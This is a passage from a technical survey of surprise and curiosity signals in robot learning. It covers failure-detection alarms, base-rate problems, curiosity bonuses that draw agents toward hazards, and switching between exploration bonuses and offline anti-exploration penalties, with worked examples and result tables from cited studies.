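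### Choosing the response

An alarm can make the robot slow down, stop, ask for help or switch to a backup controller, a simpler program whose behaviour engineers can check in advance. The right choice depends on the machine. An arm at a table can usually stop safely, but a quadcopter that cuts its motors will fall, so its backup might hover and land. Domberg and Schildbach suggest an emergency stop, but their experiments only measured the error and did not trigger a stop.

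Other responses depend on a guess about the cause. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025) assume that surprising input comes from a faulty sensor, so their agent rejects it. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), a robot that continues to learn treats a high error as evidence that it or its surroundings have changed. Either response could make things worse if the guess is wrong. For example, an agent that rejects input from a working sensor may be ignoring a real obstacle.

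How many false alarms are acceptable also depends on the robot's job. Römer and colleagues contrast robots that assist in surgery, where an early warning may justify extra false alarms, with robots that sort goods, where a misplaced parcel is rarely dangerous and a person has to check every alarm.

### How well alarms detect failures

Römer and colleagues tested their system on three simulated tasks and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair under a table). To cause failures, they changed conditions such as block size, the twist of the rope and the chair's starting position. Alongside RND, they measured the policy's uncertainty by sampling many possible action sequences and checking how widely they scattered. They used entropy to measure the scatter because a policy can produce two very different plans without being uncertain, as when a robot can pass an obstacle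 on either side.

Ward and colleagues used recordings of a two-armed robot handling cables in a data centre. A technician controlled it from more than 7,000 miles away, so the test did not involve a learned policy. The main failure was dropping the cable.

| Alarm | Failures caught | Successful or normal runs without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Römer and colleagues: RND | 89% | 45% |
| Römer and colleagues: action uncertainty | 92% | 56% |
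| Römer and colleagues: both required | 92% | 65% |
| Ward and colleagues: prediction error | 87.5% | 88.3% |
| Ward and colleagues: predicted uncertainty | 95.1% | 87.9% |

The two studies are not comparable, because their tasks differ and Ward and colleagues tested on only nine failures and seven normal runs. In the other study, requiring both signals without a conformal threshold gave fewer false alarms, but still flagged about a third of successful runs. With a conformal threshold that changes over time, the combined alarm did not flag 84% of successful runs, but it caught only 72% of failures.

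By contrast, *VLA-FAIL* (2026) raises an alarm if either of its two detectors does. When Römer and colleagues tried this rule with their own signals, it caught every failure but raised no alarm on only 5% of successful runs. A conformal threshold raised that share to 43% and caught 93% of failures.

Xu and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes cleared. Random guessing scores 50%. The best signal for each task averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots.

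Longer tasks are much harder. In *Foresight*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared detectors on three sets of simulated tasks. The table shows each detector's balanced accuracy, with the average length of a successful run at the top of each column.

| Detector | 253 steps | 1,484 steps | 8,557 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method of Xu and colleagues | 82% | 50% | 52% |
| RND | 83% | 68% | 54% |
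| *Foresight*, each moment judged separately | 80% | 71% | 56% |
| *Foresight*, with the history of the run | 94% | 80% | 78% |

On the longest tasks, the two detectors trained only on successes did little better than chance. Zhang and colleagues explain that the meaning of a scene depends on what the robot has already done. For example, an object on a table is a familiar scene and is normal before the robot grasps the object, but if the robot has just tried to lift it, the same familiar scene means the grasp failed.

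Both versions of *Foresight* learn from runs labelled as successes or failures, and both use a world model's predictions. But the version that judges each moment separately also did badly on the longest tasks, so the labels alone do not account for the improvement, and the detector needs to use information from earlier in the run.

### Surprise in road driving

Researchers at the self-driving car company Waymo have measured surprise on public roads. Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023), in *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, use a model that predicts the probability of each position a road user might reach. One of their measures, surprisal, compares what happened with a prediction made a short time earlier:

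*surprisal = −log(probability of what happened)*

A manoeuvre has a surprisal of about 0.7 if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if the probability was 0.01. Another measure, Bayesian surprise, compares an older and a newer prediction about the same future moment. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues also propose Antithesis, which rises only when an outcome that seemed unlikely becomes more likely.

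They tried the measures on two recorded events, one in which a car suddenly cut in front of another and one in which a car braked hard during a right turn. Antithesis was zero more often than Bayesian surprise, which makes its peaks easier to pick out. Its peaks were smaller when the two predictions being compared were made closer together, because they had less time to diverge. Two events are too few to establish a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. The proposed uses are mainly in research and evaluation, such as finding traffic conflicts in recordings.

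*Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios* (2025) measures how much a self-driving vehicle could surprise others. The best version of the measure correlated at more than 0.82 with a model of human judgements about which scenes involve real interaction. The measure helps developers select test scenes, but a scene can be interactive without being dangerous.

An older definition of a traffic conflict, which Dinparastdjadid and colleagues quote, separates surprise from danger. It requires that one road user do something unusual and that this put another at risk of a collision unless someone takes evasive action. A surprise measure addresses only the first condition.

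### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate alarm will mostly be wrong if hazards are rare. Suppose that a hazard occurs once in 10,000 steps, and that the alarm detects 95% of hazards but also goes off on 1% of safe steps. Over 10,000 steps, the expected numbers are:

*true alarms = 1 × 0.95 = 0.95*

*false alarms = 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100*

Only about 1% of the alarms are real. For half of them to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000 steps. High surprise values often come in bursts, so the robot might make fewer than 100 false stops for each real one, but there would still be about ten even if every false burst lasted ten steps.

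This problem tends not to show in detection studies because they include many failures. In the rope task of Römer and colleagues, half of the test runs failed. At that rate, an alarm that catches 92% of failures and stays silent on 65% of successes is right 72% of the time it goes off. If one run in 100 fails, the same alarm is right less than 3% of the time, and a person who checks every alarm will find about 38 false ones for each real one.

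### Harmless surprises and familiar dangers

Many false alarms come from harmless novelty. Ward and colleagues warn that a change in background colour could set off their alarm. The alarm's signal also rose when the robot made several unsuccessful attempts to grab a cable, which were rare in the training data but did not count as failures.

Surprise can also be low in a dangerous situation if that situation resembles normal operation. After Ward and colleagues' robot dropped the cable, the cable was out of view and the grippers were empty, as they often are in normal operation. The surprise signal therefore returned to normal even though the task had failed. The signal had risen sharply before the drop, so a system that stored the alarm would still have caught this failure, but one that checked only the current value would have classified the state after the drop as normal.

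Robots often fail even in familiar conditions. In the simulated tasks of Römer and colleagues, they failed 11%, 40% and 60% of the time when nothing had changed. RND was still useful there, because its average value was higher in these failures than in successful runs under changed conditions. A robot that starts in a familiar scene can make small mistakes that lead it into an unfamiliar one. But a surprise alarm gets no such signal when the model has learned to predict the dangerous event itself.

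### What defenders of these alarms reply

The main argument for surprise alarms is that they don't need a list of hazards. Xu and colleagues show how varied failures can be even in a simple task, placing a square nut on a peg. The same policy sometimes failed to pick up the nut, dropped it early or late, or left it tilted in different directions. For some machines, collecting examples of failure would be dangerous.

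The results on long tasks weaken this argument, because labelled failures appear to help there. But detectors trained on failures have trouble with novelty too. Zhang and colleagues trained a detector on runs of a policy that rarely recovered from mistakes, then tested it on one that sometimes recovered. Its balanced accuracy was only 52%. They suggest that it may have mistaken the recoveries for failures.

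Defenders also point out that the alarm can be combined with other checks. In the base-rate example, suppose a second check is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the alarm's. If the robot responds only when both signal a hazard, it detects 90% of hazards, and false alarms fall from about 100 to about one per 10,000 steps. Nearly half of the alarms are then real. Real checks are unlikely to do this well, because the same strange scene can cause errors in both. Römer and colleagues note that their two signals are not independent.

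Domberg and Schildbach suggest using knowledge of the task to weight prediction error, which they do not present as a direct measure of safety. In a car, for example, an error in the predicted sideways position matters more than one along the road because it is harder for the driver to correct. Weighting requires some of the knowledge about hazards that the alarm was supposed to do without, but deciding which errors matter is easier than listing everything that could go wrong.

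## What goes wrong when one agent does both

An agent that earns a bonus for surprise often heads for situations that would set off a surprise alarm. Burda and colleagues explained 16 spikes in the RND bonus during one game of *Montezuma's Revenge*, and 12 of them came when the agent lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy.

Once an agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with hazards. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues saw similar behaviour in *Pitfall!*. They tentatively attribute it to dangerous states being hard to reach, which leaves few of them in the agent's past experience and keeps the bonus there high.

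They did not test this explanation, but it is plausible. An agent can stay in a safe corridor indefinitely, but a mistake near the skull ends the visit, so the agent collects data about the skull more slowly. An alarm built on the same RND signal would go off at the skull, so the bonus would train the agent to set off its own alarm.

### When death is boring

Curiosity can also teach an agent to stay alive. In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues trained agents without the game's score or any signal that a game had ended. Dying only returned the agents to the opening scene. They learned to avoid dying because they had seen that scene many times and could predict it well.

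In *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and each hit removes a brick. The pattern of remaining bricks becomes more complicated as the game goes on, which keeps the curiosity reward high. When the player runs out of lives, the full wall returns and the reward drops. Curious agents therefore kept the ball in play and scored points, even though they were not rewarded for scoring.

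This protection lasts only while the start is more boring than what lies ahead. *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity* (2023) tracked the prediction error at an agent's starting point during a long run without resets. The error rose again because the model had stopped training on that place and forgot it. An agent that survives long may therefore find the start interesting again, which would make death less of a deterrent.

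### What dying appears to cost

The apparent cost of death also depends on whether the agent counts the curiosity rewards it would collect after a game over. Suppose an agent at the edge of explored territory earns a curiosity reward of 1 per step, and each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 1%. Its expected future reward is 1 / 0.01 = 100. If it dies, it has to spend 100 steps crossing familiar ground, at 0.2 per step, before it is back where it was:

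*value after death = 0.2 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) / 0.01 + 0.99¹⁰⁰ × 100 ≈ 49*

An agent that dies loses about 100 − 49 = 51 if the total continues across the game over, or the full 100 if the total stops there.

Suppose the agent faces a risky jump with a 70% chance of success, which would add 40 to future curiosity rewards, and a 30% chance of death. The expected gain is 0.7 × 40 = 28. The expected loss is about 0.3 × 51 = 15 if the total continues after death and 0.3 × 100 = 30 if it stops, so the agent jumps only if the total continues. In that case, when the agent has only 10 steps to replay, dying loses it about 8, so it would take its biggest risks near the start.

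In *Montezuma's Revenge*, Burda and colleagues found that agents explored more rooms when their total curiosity reward carried on past a game over than when it stopped there. The difference was smaller when the agents were also rewarded for the game's score, and their average score was about the same either way.

However, making survival valuable can discourage an agent from finishing its task. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes agents that received only positive rewards while learning to imitate demonstrations. They prolonged every attempt to the time limit and never learned the task, because finishing it would have ended the rewards. A curiosity reward that is always positive and stops at the end of an attempt creates the same incentive.

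Whether the agent counts surprise as a reward or as a danger warning, the calculation leaves out the actual damage. If a robot falls down the stairs, the repair bill counts only if the developer includes it.

### The lava-and-ice experiment

Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) directly measured the trade-off between discovery and death in *From Curiosity to Competence*. Their agent moved around a grid with walls, lava and ice, and at each step it could move forward, turn left or turn right. Lava killed it, and ice made its movements random. It started in a corner and had to pass a bottleneck of walls and lava to get out. Beyond that was a larger area it could reach by a shortcut across the ice or by a longer, more reliable route.

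The agent had no task. It built a model of the grid by counting what followed each action, and received a reward for novelty, information gain or empowerment. Empowerment measures how much the agent's choice of action determines what happens next. It is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, if three actions reliably lead to three different states, and zero if the outcome does not depend on the action.

Mantiuk and colleagues also tried the sum and the product of information gain and empowerment. They ran each agent for 10,000 steps and repeated this five times.

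The agent that sought information discovered the most states, but it often died because it kept trying to predict the ice perfectly and slid into the lava. The agent that sought empowerment never died, because it stayed where it started. An agent rewarded with the sum of the two had a better ratio of discoveries to deaths. It explored most of the grid and avoided places it could not control once it had recognised them.

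In theory, the information gain from visiting ice should fade, as it does for a coin the agent has tossed many times. But learning the probabilities of several outcomes takes more visits than learning one fixed outcome, and each extra visit to the ice could kill the agent.

Combining the rewards also helped a second agent, which learned its own world model from images over a million steps, but the benefit was weaker and less clear. With empowerment alone, this agent explored the room where it started but never got past the bottleneck. In a separate test with randomly moving walls and no hazards, the information-seeking version fixated on the walls and rarely reached the goal, so its measure of information gain was still picking up noise.

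The sum worked on the grid because an agent that lost control on the ice slid into lava and died. Empowerment does not measure harm, so ice in the middle of an empty field would score just as badly. Firm ground beside lava would score as well as any other firm ground, since each action there still has a predictable result.

### Adding a direct measure of harm

Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combined curiosity with a penalty for harm itself. They used a five-fingered robot hand with touch sensors and penalised sudden increases in force. In simulation, when the hand was rewarded only for surprise, its hardest impact in each attempt was typically 5 to 15 newtons. Adding the penalty reduced this to 0 to 5 newtons.

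The penalty caused a different problem when the hand had to press a block with more than 5 newtons of force. Agents with the penalty but no curiosity learned to touch nothing, because they incurred the penalty before they had ever earned the task reward. Adding a general reward for surprise led agents to explore unusual hand positions, but they still rarely touched the block.

What worked was curiosity about the penalty. The agent predicted how large each penalty would be, and earned a reward when the prediction was wrong. To stop it from seeking out violent surprises, Huang and colleagues used a weight, *a*, that falls from 1 towards 0 as the penalty grows:

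*reward from contact = a × surprise about the penalty − (1 − a) × penalty*

Suppose a light touch has a penalty of 0.5, a surprise of 2 and a weight of 0.9. Its reward is 1.8 − 0.05 = 1.75. A hard blow with a penalty of 8 and a weight of 0 has a reward of −8, however surprising it is.

Agents with this reward learned to press the block gently, both in simulation and on a real hand. They also did best with a fragile block that broke if an impact exceeded 3 newtons. The method suits this task because the hand can measure harm directly and learn from mild cases, whereas a robot near a ledge has no mild fall to learn from.

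### How the alarm wears off

A developer might keep the curiosity bonus and rely on a separate alarm for safety. But if the bonus and the alarm use the same model, and that model keeps learning, the bonus wears the alarm down. A simple surprise signal shows how:

*surprise = 1 / √(number of visits)*

*Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to a state, as a near-optimal exploration bonus for small environments. Suppose the agent also uses this signal as its measure of surprise, and an alarm goes off whenever it is above 0.2. The signal is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.2 on the 25th, so the alarm is silent from the 25th visit on. Halving the threshold to 0.1 would only delay this until the 100th visit.

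The curiosity bonus encourages the agent to keep visiting the place. After 25 visits, the place is familiar enough that the alarm no longer goes off, and the agent has collected a total bonus of 1 + 0.71 + 0.58 + …, or about 8.6, for those visits.

Repeated visits to a place lower the agent's surprise without making the place safer. If each of 25 visits carries a 1% risk of a serious accident, the agent has a 78% chance (0.99²⁵) of completing them all without one. Surprise then no longer warns it of the danger, and it has no experience of the accident. If it has accidents and survives them, its model learns to predict them, which also lowers the surprise.

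A developer can prevent this by freezing the alarm's model. Römer and colleagues, for example, trained their RND alarm on a set of successful runs rather than on what the robot encountered later. But a frozen alarm keeps going off at harmless things the robot has since seen hundreds of times.

One recent design deliberately makes the alarm less sensitive as the surroundings become familiar. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that calculates a "fear" signal from predicted harm and the model's uncertainty. An expert takes over when fear exceeds a threshold, which rises as "curiosity", the model's prediction error, falls.

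Suppose the threshold is 0.3 at an unfamiliar junction and rises to 0.6 as the junction becomes familiar. A fear of 0.4 would bring in the expert at first, but later the agent would keep control, even though the predicted harm is the same. This is reasonable if the agent has learned to handle the junction by then. The system encourages this learning by training the agent on the expert's takeovers and penalising fear, and Hu and colleagues report fewer safety violations in their tests. But the threshold depends on how well the model predicts the junction, which may improve faster than the agent's driving.

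Real surprise signals do not fade as neatly as 1/√n. *Flipping Coins* notes that nobody knows how quickly the RND bonus falls with repeated visits. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a signal that includes noise may never fade. If it doesn't, the danger alarm would keep going off near static.

An agent that forgets a danger can be surprised by it again, but it may also repeat the accident. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) found that agents periodically returned to catastrophic states after forgetting about them. They added a separate model that predicts the probability of an imminent catastrophe, and used its predictions to penalise the agent during learning. The predicted probability can be high even in a completely familiar place.

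### Five places a robot could go

The table shows a made-up case in which a robot chooses where to go next. Ignorance and noise are variances, so they add up to total surprise. The last column gives the true chance of harm per visit, which the robot does not know.

| Place | Ignorance | Noise | Total surprise | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mapped corridor | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Static screen | 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0 |
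| Unvisited room | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 0.01 |
| Unvisited ledge | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 0.30 |
| Familiar lava edge | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.50 |

A bonus on total surprise sends the robot to the screen, where it is safe but learns nothing. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) proves with a simple example that better training would not necessarily fix this. A machine has a bell that will ring once at an unknown time, or never. At the start, the agent can inspect the machine to find out whether the bell will ever ring, but doing so permanently turns off a display of random digits and colours. If it skips the inspection, it keeps the display but can never get that answer.

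Viteri and colleagues show that an agent that perfectly maximises a reward for improbable observations always skips the inspection. So does an agent that perfectly maximises a bonus for rarely seen observations, if the run lasts at least 64 steps. An agent that maximises empowerment skips it too, because the display responds to its buttons.

A bonus on ignorance alone solves the problem of the screen, but gives the room and the ledge the same score of 1.5. If the robot picks between them at random, its chance of harm is (0.01 + 0.30) / 2, or about 16%. A penalty on total surprise is more dangerous here, because it rates the lava edge as highly as the corridor, and a random choice between those two gives a 25% chance of harm. An alarm with a threshold of 1 would miss the lava edge, the most dangerous place, but go off at the screen, the room and the ledge.

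In *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), simulated robot arms explored with a bonus for uncertainty, and the standard test afterwards used no bonus. When the researchers penalised uncertainty instead, average success fell from 86% to 51% at pressing a coffee-machine button, from 78% to 31% at opening a drawer, from 36% to 6% at a sweeping task, and from 90% to 86% at opening a tap.

Results varied a lot between runs. Nabail and colleagues also did not count accidents, so the penalty may have had benefits they did not measure. The standard test used a learned policy, while the cautious test planned each move, which may explain part of the drop. The researchers speculate that their uncertainty signal is useful for exploration but not a reliable proxy for risk.

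Combining a bonus and a penalty doesn't help if both depend on the same number. A bonus of 0.5 × surprise and a penalty of 0.3 × surprise add up to a bonus of 0.2 × surprise, which ranks the five places in the same order as before. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an agent that switches between seeking and avoiding surprise, depending on which gives it more influence over how much surprise it gets. Either choice would still leave the room tied with the ledge, and the corridor tied with the lava edge.

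No other formula based only on ignorance and noise can break these ties, because the tied places have the same values for both. A depth reading that shows where the floor ends could distinguish the ledge from the room.

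## Switching between bonus and penalty by stage of training

The simplest way to get both curiosity and caution from one surprise signal is to change its sign during development. The signal is a bonus when the agent can try things and recover from its mistakes, and a penalty when it can't.

The clearest case is the difference between offline and online learning. An offline agent learns from a fixed set of recordings, such as logs of a robot under human control, and takes no actions of its own during training. An online agent acts and learns from the results. Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration*, point out that an online agent that overestimates an unfamiliar action will try it, get a poor result and lower its estimate. An offline agent can't test its estimates this way, and it tends to favour the action with the highest estimated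 value, which may be the one it has overestimated most.

Rezaeifar and colleagues therefore subtract an exploration bonus where an online agent would add one, and call this anti-exploration. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the pessimistic version of Q-learning, a standard algorithm, as the offline counterpart of the optimistic online version. A drawback of the penalty, according to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that the agent avoids options with little data even if they are good.

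Pessimism is not always the better choice offline. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) discusses this for bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average rewards. Pessimism does better when the recordings often include good options, but optimism may do better when good options rarely appear in them and are therefore uncertain. So a penalty is safer with recordings of a skilled driver than with recordings of random driving.

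### The paired update

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation*, put the two uses side by side. As an agent learns, it moves its value estimate for an action towards a target, which combines the reward it received with the estimated value of what comes next:

*online target = reward + weight × surprise + discount × best value estimate at the next step*

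*offline target = reward + discount × (value estimate of the next action − weight × surprise of the next action)*

The surprise term changes its place in the calculation as well as its sign. Rezaeifar and colleagues explain that every action an offline agent trains on comes from the recordings, so the action's surprise is close to zero and subtracting it has almost no effect. Unfamiliar actions enter the calculation only when the agent evaluates what it might do next.

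Suppose a recorded action earned 1 point, the discount is 0.9 and the weight is 1. At the next step, a familiar action has an estimated value of 5 and a surprise of 0, while an unfamiliar action has a mistaken estimate of 9 and a surprise of 6. Without a penalty, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1, and a penalty on the recorded action would not change it. A penalty on the next action reduces the unfamiliar action's value to 9 − 6 = 3, so the agent prefers the familiar one and the target falls to 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5.

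The input to the signal changes too. Yang and colleagues measure how unfamiliar a state is in online training, but in offline training they measure how unfamiliar an action is in a given state. A developer who moves from one stage to the other therefore needs to retrain the signal as well as reverse its sign.

### The dispute over RND as a penalty

RND works well as a bonus, but researchers have disagreed about whether it works as a penalty. Rezaeifar and colleagues found that its value barely differed between a simulated walking robot's recorded actions and altered ones, such as random actions or recorded actions with added noise. They instead used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an action and its state into 12 numbers and then reconstructs the action. The reconstruction error was mostly higher for altered actions, much as Pomerleau's reconstruction error was higher for unfamiliar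 roads.

Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2023) and got the opposite result. RND separated recorded actions from altered ones about as well as an ensemble of 25 networks did. The only difference they found was in the earlier code, where the predictor had two fewer layers than the fixed network it had to copy, which may have made it too small. They could not be sure, because the earlier paper did not list its final settings.

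But agents with the RND penalty still performed badly. Nikulin and colleagues suspected that the penalty detected unfamiliar actions without guiding the agent back to familiar ones. A policy network learns through small adjustments, each in the direction that seems to lower the penalty, and it stops improving if those directions are erratic.

To test this, they removed the value estimates, leaving the agent little to do except lower the penalty. It should have learned to copy the recorded actions. With the usual design, which joins the state and action into one list of inputs, the penalty stayed far too high, and the policy sometimes moved further from the recordings.

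The repair was to let the state rescale and shift the fixed network's response to the action, a technique called FiLM:

*adjusted response = scale(state) × response to action + shift(state)*

In a small example with two-dimensional actions, the directions from the old design were useful only near the right action. With FiLM, they pointed towards it from everywhere, so the agent could lower the penalty and copy the recordings.

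Yang and colleagues had a different complaint, which applies to the bonus as well. RND gives different values to different inputs before any training, and afterwards its values don't closely match how often each input appeared. Their version, distributional RND, uses ten fixed random networks. Each time an input appears, the predictor trains to copy one of them, chosen at random. The ideal prediction is the average of the outputs chosen so far, which settles down as visits accumulate. This makes it possible to estimate the number of visits:

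*estimate of 1 / visits = (prediction² − mean²) / variance*

The mean and variance are those of the fixed networks' outputs. Suppose two fixed networks output 1 and 3, so the mean is 2 and the variance is 1. After one visit, the prediction is 1 or 3. Its square averages 5, so the estimate averages (5 − 4) / 1 = 1. After two visits, the prediction is equally likely to be 1, 2, 2 or 3. Its square averages 4.5, so the estimate averages 0.5, the correct value.

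However, a single estimate can be badly wrong. For example, a prediction of 1 gives an estimate of −3. Yang and colleagues therefore also add the squared distance between the prediction and the mean, a term that is more reliable for inputs the agent has rarely seen.

The table shows average scores on recorded data from simulated robots, where 0 matches random actions and 100 matches an expert. The autoencoder's running average covers 12 sets of recordings, and the others cover 18.

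| Penalty | Running, hopping and walking | Finding a way through mazes | Using a robot hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder (2021) | 50.3 | – | 42.6 |
| RND with FiLM, original results (2023) | 85.2 | 76.6 | – |
| RND with FiLM, as listed in 2024 | 82.6 | 60.9 | 12.9 |
| Distributional RND (2024) | 86.0 | 76.0 | 23.5 |

FiLM made RND competitive with ensembles of up to 500 networks on the running tasks. Whether distributional RND improved on RND with FiLM depends on which of the latter's reported scores are used. On the robot hand, both methods did worse than imitating the recordings, which scored 36.7, so the doubts of Rezaeifar and colleagues are still partly justified for complicated movements.

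When used as a bonus, distributional RND had the highest final scores of the methods Yang and colleagues compared on three Atari games, including *Montezuma's Revenge*. One method can therefore supply both a bonus and a penalty, but the penalty needs careful tuning. On the running tasks, the penalty weight they used to train the policy ranged from 0.05 to 15. With one set of walking data, lowering one of the two penalty weights from 3 to 1 cut the score from 109.6 to 61.3.

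### Agents that always avoid surprise

Some agents treat surprise as bad throughout. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, reward an agent for reaching states that resemble those it has already visited in the current run:

*reward = log(estimated probability of the new state)*

This reward is the surprisal from the Waymo driving study with its sign reversed, so improbable states earn less. The agent tries to maximise its total reward over the whole run, so it may accept some surprise now to have less later. Berseth and colleagues give the example of a robot outdoors in changeable weather. Building a shelter takes the robot through unfamiliar states, but conditions inside are more predictable.

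Without any reward for the task, the agents learned to play *Tetris*, shoot enemies in *Doom* and keep a simulated figure balanced at the edge of a cliff. In each task, disorder grows unless the agent acts. For example, a *Tetris* board fills up with badly placed blocks, and clearing rows keeps it in a familiar state.

The standard objection to an agent that avoids surprise is that it would find a dark, unchanging room and stay there. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* reports that, in a maze where nothing moved, a surprise-avoiding agent learned to stand still, while a surprise-seeking agent learned to reach the goal.

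Berseth and colleagues reply that the real world is rarely so quiet. Unexpected events keep happening, so an agent has to work to keep its surroundings predictable. This is a good defence of the method in *Tetris* or bad weather, but it doesn't answer the objection for quiet places such as the maze.

Another reply is to build in an expectation of what the agent should observe, as some related methods do. A robot that expects a charged battery would find a dark room more surprising as its battery ran down. The expectation then acts as a goal set by the designer. Berseth and colleagues also combined surprise avoidance with an ordinary task reward and found that this sped up learning.

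A robot that stays in a dark room may be useless, but it is unlikely to hurt anyone. An unchanging harmful state is a more serious safety problem. For example, if a robot starts a run lying across a fire exit, that position soon becomes familiar, and the surprise penalty encourages it to stay.

### Learning which sign to use

The agent in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* that switches between seeking and avoiding surprise chooses a sign before each attempt. It learns from how much it changed the entropy of the states it visited, meaning how varied and unpredictable they were:

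*feedback = |entropy − entropy with random actions| / entropy with random actions*

Suppose random actions give an entropy of 10. If seeking surprise raises it to 15, the feedback is 0.5. If avoiding surprise lowers it to 8, the feedback is 0.2, so the agent learns to seek surprise more often.

This agent learned to seek surprise in the maze and avoid it in *Tetris*, and did well at both without a task reward. It also had to catch butterflies that flew at random. On a large map with few butterflies, it learned to avoid surprise and caught most of them, since a caught butterfly no longer moves unpredictably. When the butterflies were densely packed, even random movement caught many of them. The agent could affect the amount of surprise more by evading butterflies than by catching them, so it evaded them and scored badly.

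The feedback measures how much influence the agent has, whether or not that influence is useful or safe. A robot that can easily make a tidy warehouse chaotic would get strong feedback for doing so.

### When to switch

The right time to switch depends partly on how long the agent will be in use. Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025) analyse this for bandit problems in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*. Suppose a delivery robot has taken route A 100 times, with an average reward of 0.6, and route B four times, with an average of 0.5. If the margin of uncertainty is 1/√(number of trips), A's true value is probably between 0.5 and 0.7, and B's between 0 and 1. A pessimistic robot compares the lower ends of these ranges and takes A, while an optimistic one compares the upper ends and takes B.

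With one delivery left, the robot can't use what it would learn on route B, but with 1,000 left, testing B is worthwhile. If B's true value is 0.5, the robot loses about 2 points in total over the roughly 20 trips needed to bring B's upper end down to A's. If it is 0.8, the robot gains 0.2 points per trip, or up to 200 in total.

The algorithm of Sentenac and colleagues uses an exploration budget. It sets a benchmark slightly below the pessimist's guaranteed reward, for example 0.45 when route A guarantees 0.5. Each trip on A adds 0.05 to the budget. A trip on B could earn nothing, so the algorithm subtracts 0.45 for it. The robot takes the optimist's choice when the budget allows, and the pessimist's choice otherwise.

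The budget includes what future trips on A would add. If the robot knows it has 100 deliveries to make, it can try B immediately, and up to nine times while B's worst case remains 0. If it doesn't know the total, it starts with an estimate of two deliveries and doubles the estimate whenever it exceeds it. In this example, it would first try B on the ninth delivery.

Sentenac and colleagues prove that their algorithm does nearly as well as the better of optimism and pessimism at any point. The result applies only to bandit problems, and the budget assumes that later rewards can make up for earlier losses. That assumption fails if route B has an open stairwell, because the first trip could destroy the robot.

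### When conditions change

*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that trains a set of policies offline, ranging from optimistic ones that pursue high predicted reward to pessimistic ones that avoid uncertainty. Once online, the agent chooses a policy at every step based on the current state and the rewards so far, instead of switching at a single set time.

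The experiments used simulated robots. In the initial tests, a pessimistic policy did best when the online task matched the recordings, and an optimistic one did best when the researchers changed the task. Across 12 tasks with altered gravity, friction, noise and rewards, the full method averaged 77.3, compared with 59.4 for an agent that learned online from scratch. On average, the agent used the policy it chose most often for only 42% of steps, so it kept mixing different levels of caution.

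Performance still drops when online learning begins, which could be dangerous on a physical robot. The method also selects its starting policies by trying them out on the new task. Ranking the policies from recordings instead avoids these trials, and it lowered the average score on four changed tasks only slightly, from 82.1 to 78.4. All of these scores measure reward rather than harm, so they can't show whether an optimistic policy would be safe under changed conditions on a robot that can break.

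A developer may also switch in the other direction, using a bonus in a simulator, where crashes do no damage, and a penalty on the real robot. This can fail if the simulator's hazards differ from the real ones. Suppose the simulator has stairs but no wet floors or carpets. Curiosity has made the stairs familiar, so the penalty doesn't keep the robot away from them. A wet floor may look dry on camera, so it causes little surprise either. A harmless carpet is unfamiliar, so it gets a large penalty.

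Retraining the signal on recordings of safe operation in the real building would make the carpet familiar and the stairs unfamiliar again, but it would not help with a wet floor that looks dry.

After an abrupt change from bonus to penalty, the agent still favours the unfamiliar places it learned to seek, and needs time to unlearn this. If the weight changes gradually from +0.5 to −0.5, the agent is still attracted to unfamiliar things until the weight reaches zero, where it ignores surprise. In both cases, it is safer to finish the change in the simulator, and check that the robot's behaviour has changed too, before it starts work in the real building.

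### Why one sign is not enough

Even a well-timed switch either rewards or penalizes all surprise at any given time, so the agent still can't separate equally surprising options such as the unvisited room and the ledge. A robot looking for a cup in a new kitchen may need to open unfamiliar cupboards while keeping away from an equally unfamiliar hot stove. Choosing between bonus and penalty at every step doesn't help, because the robot can reach for either a cupboard or the stove at the same step.

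## Seeking ignorance while avoiding risk

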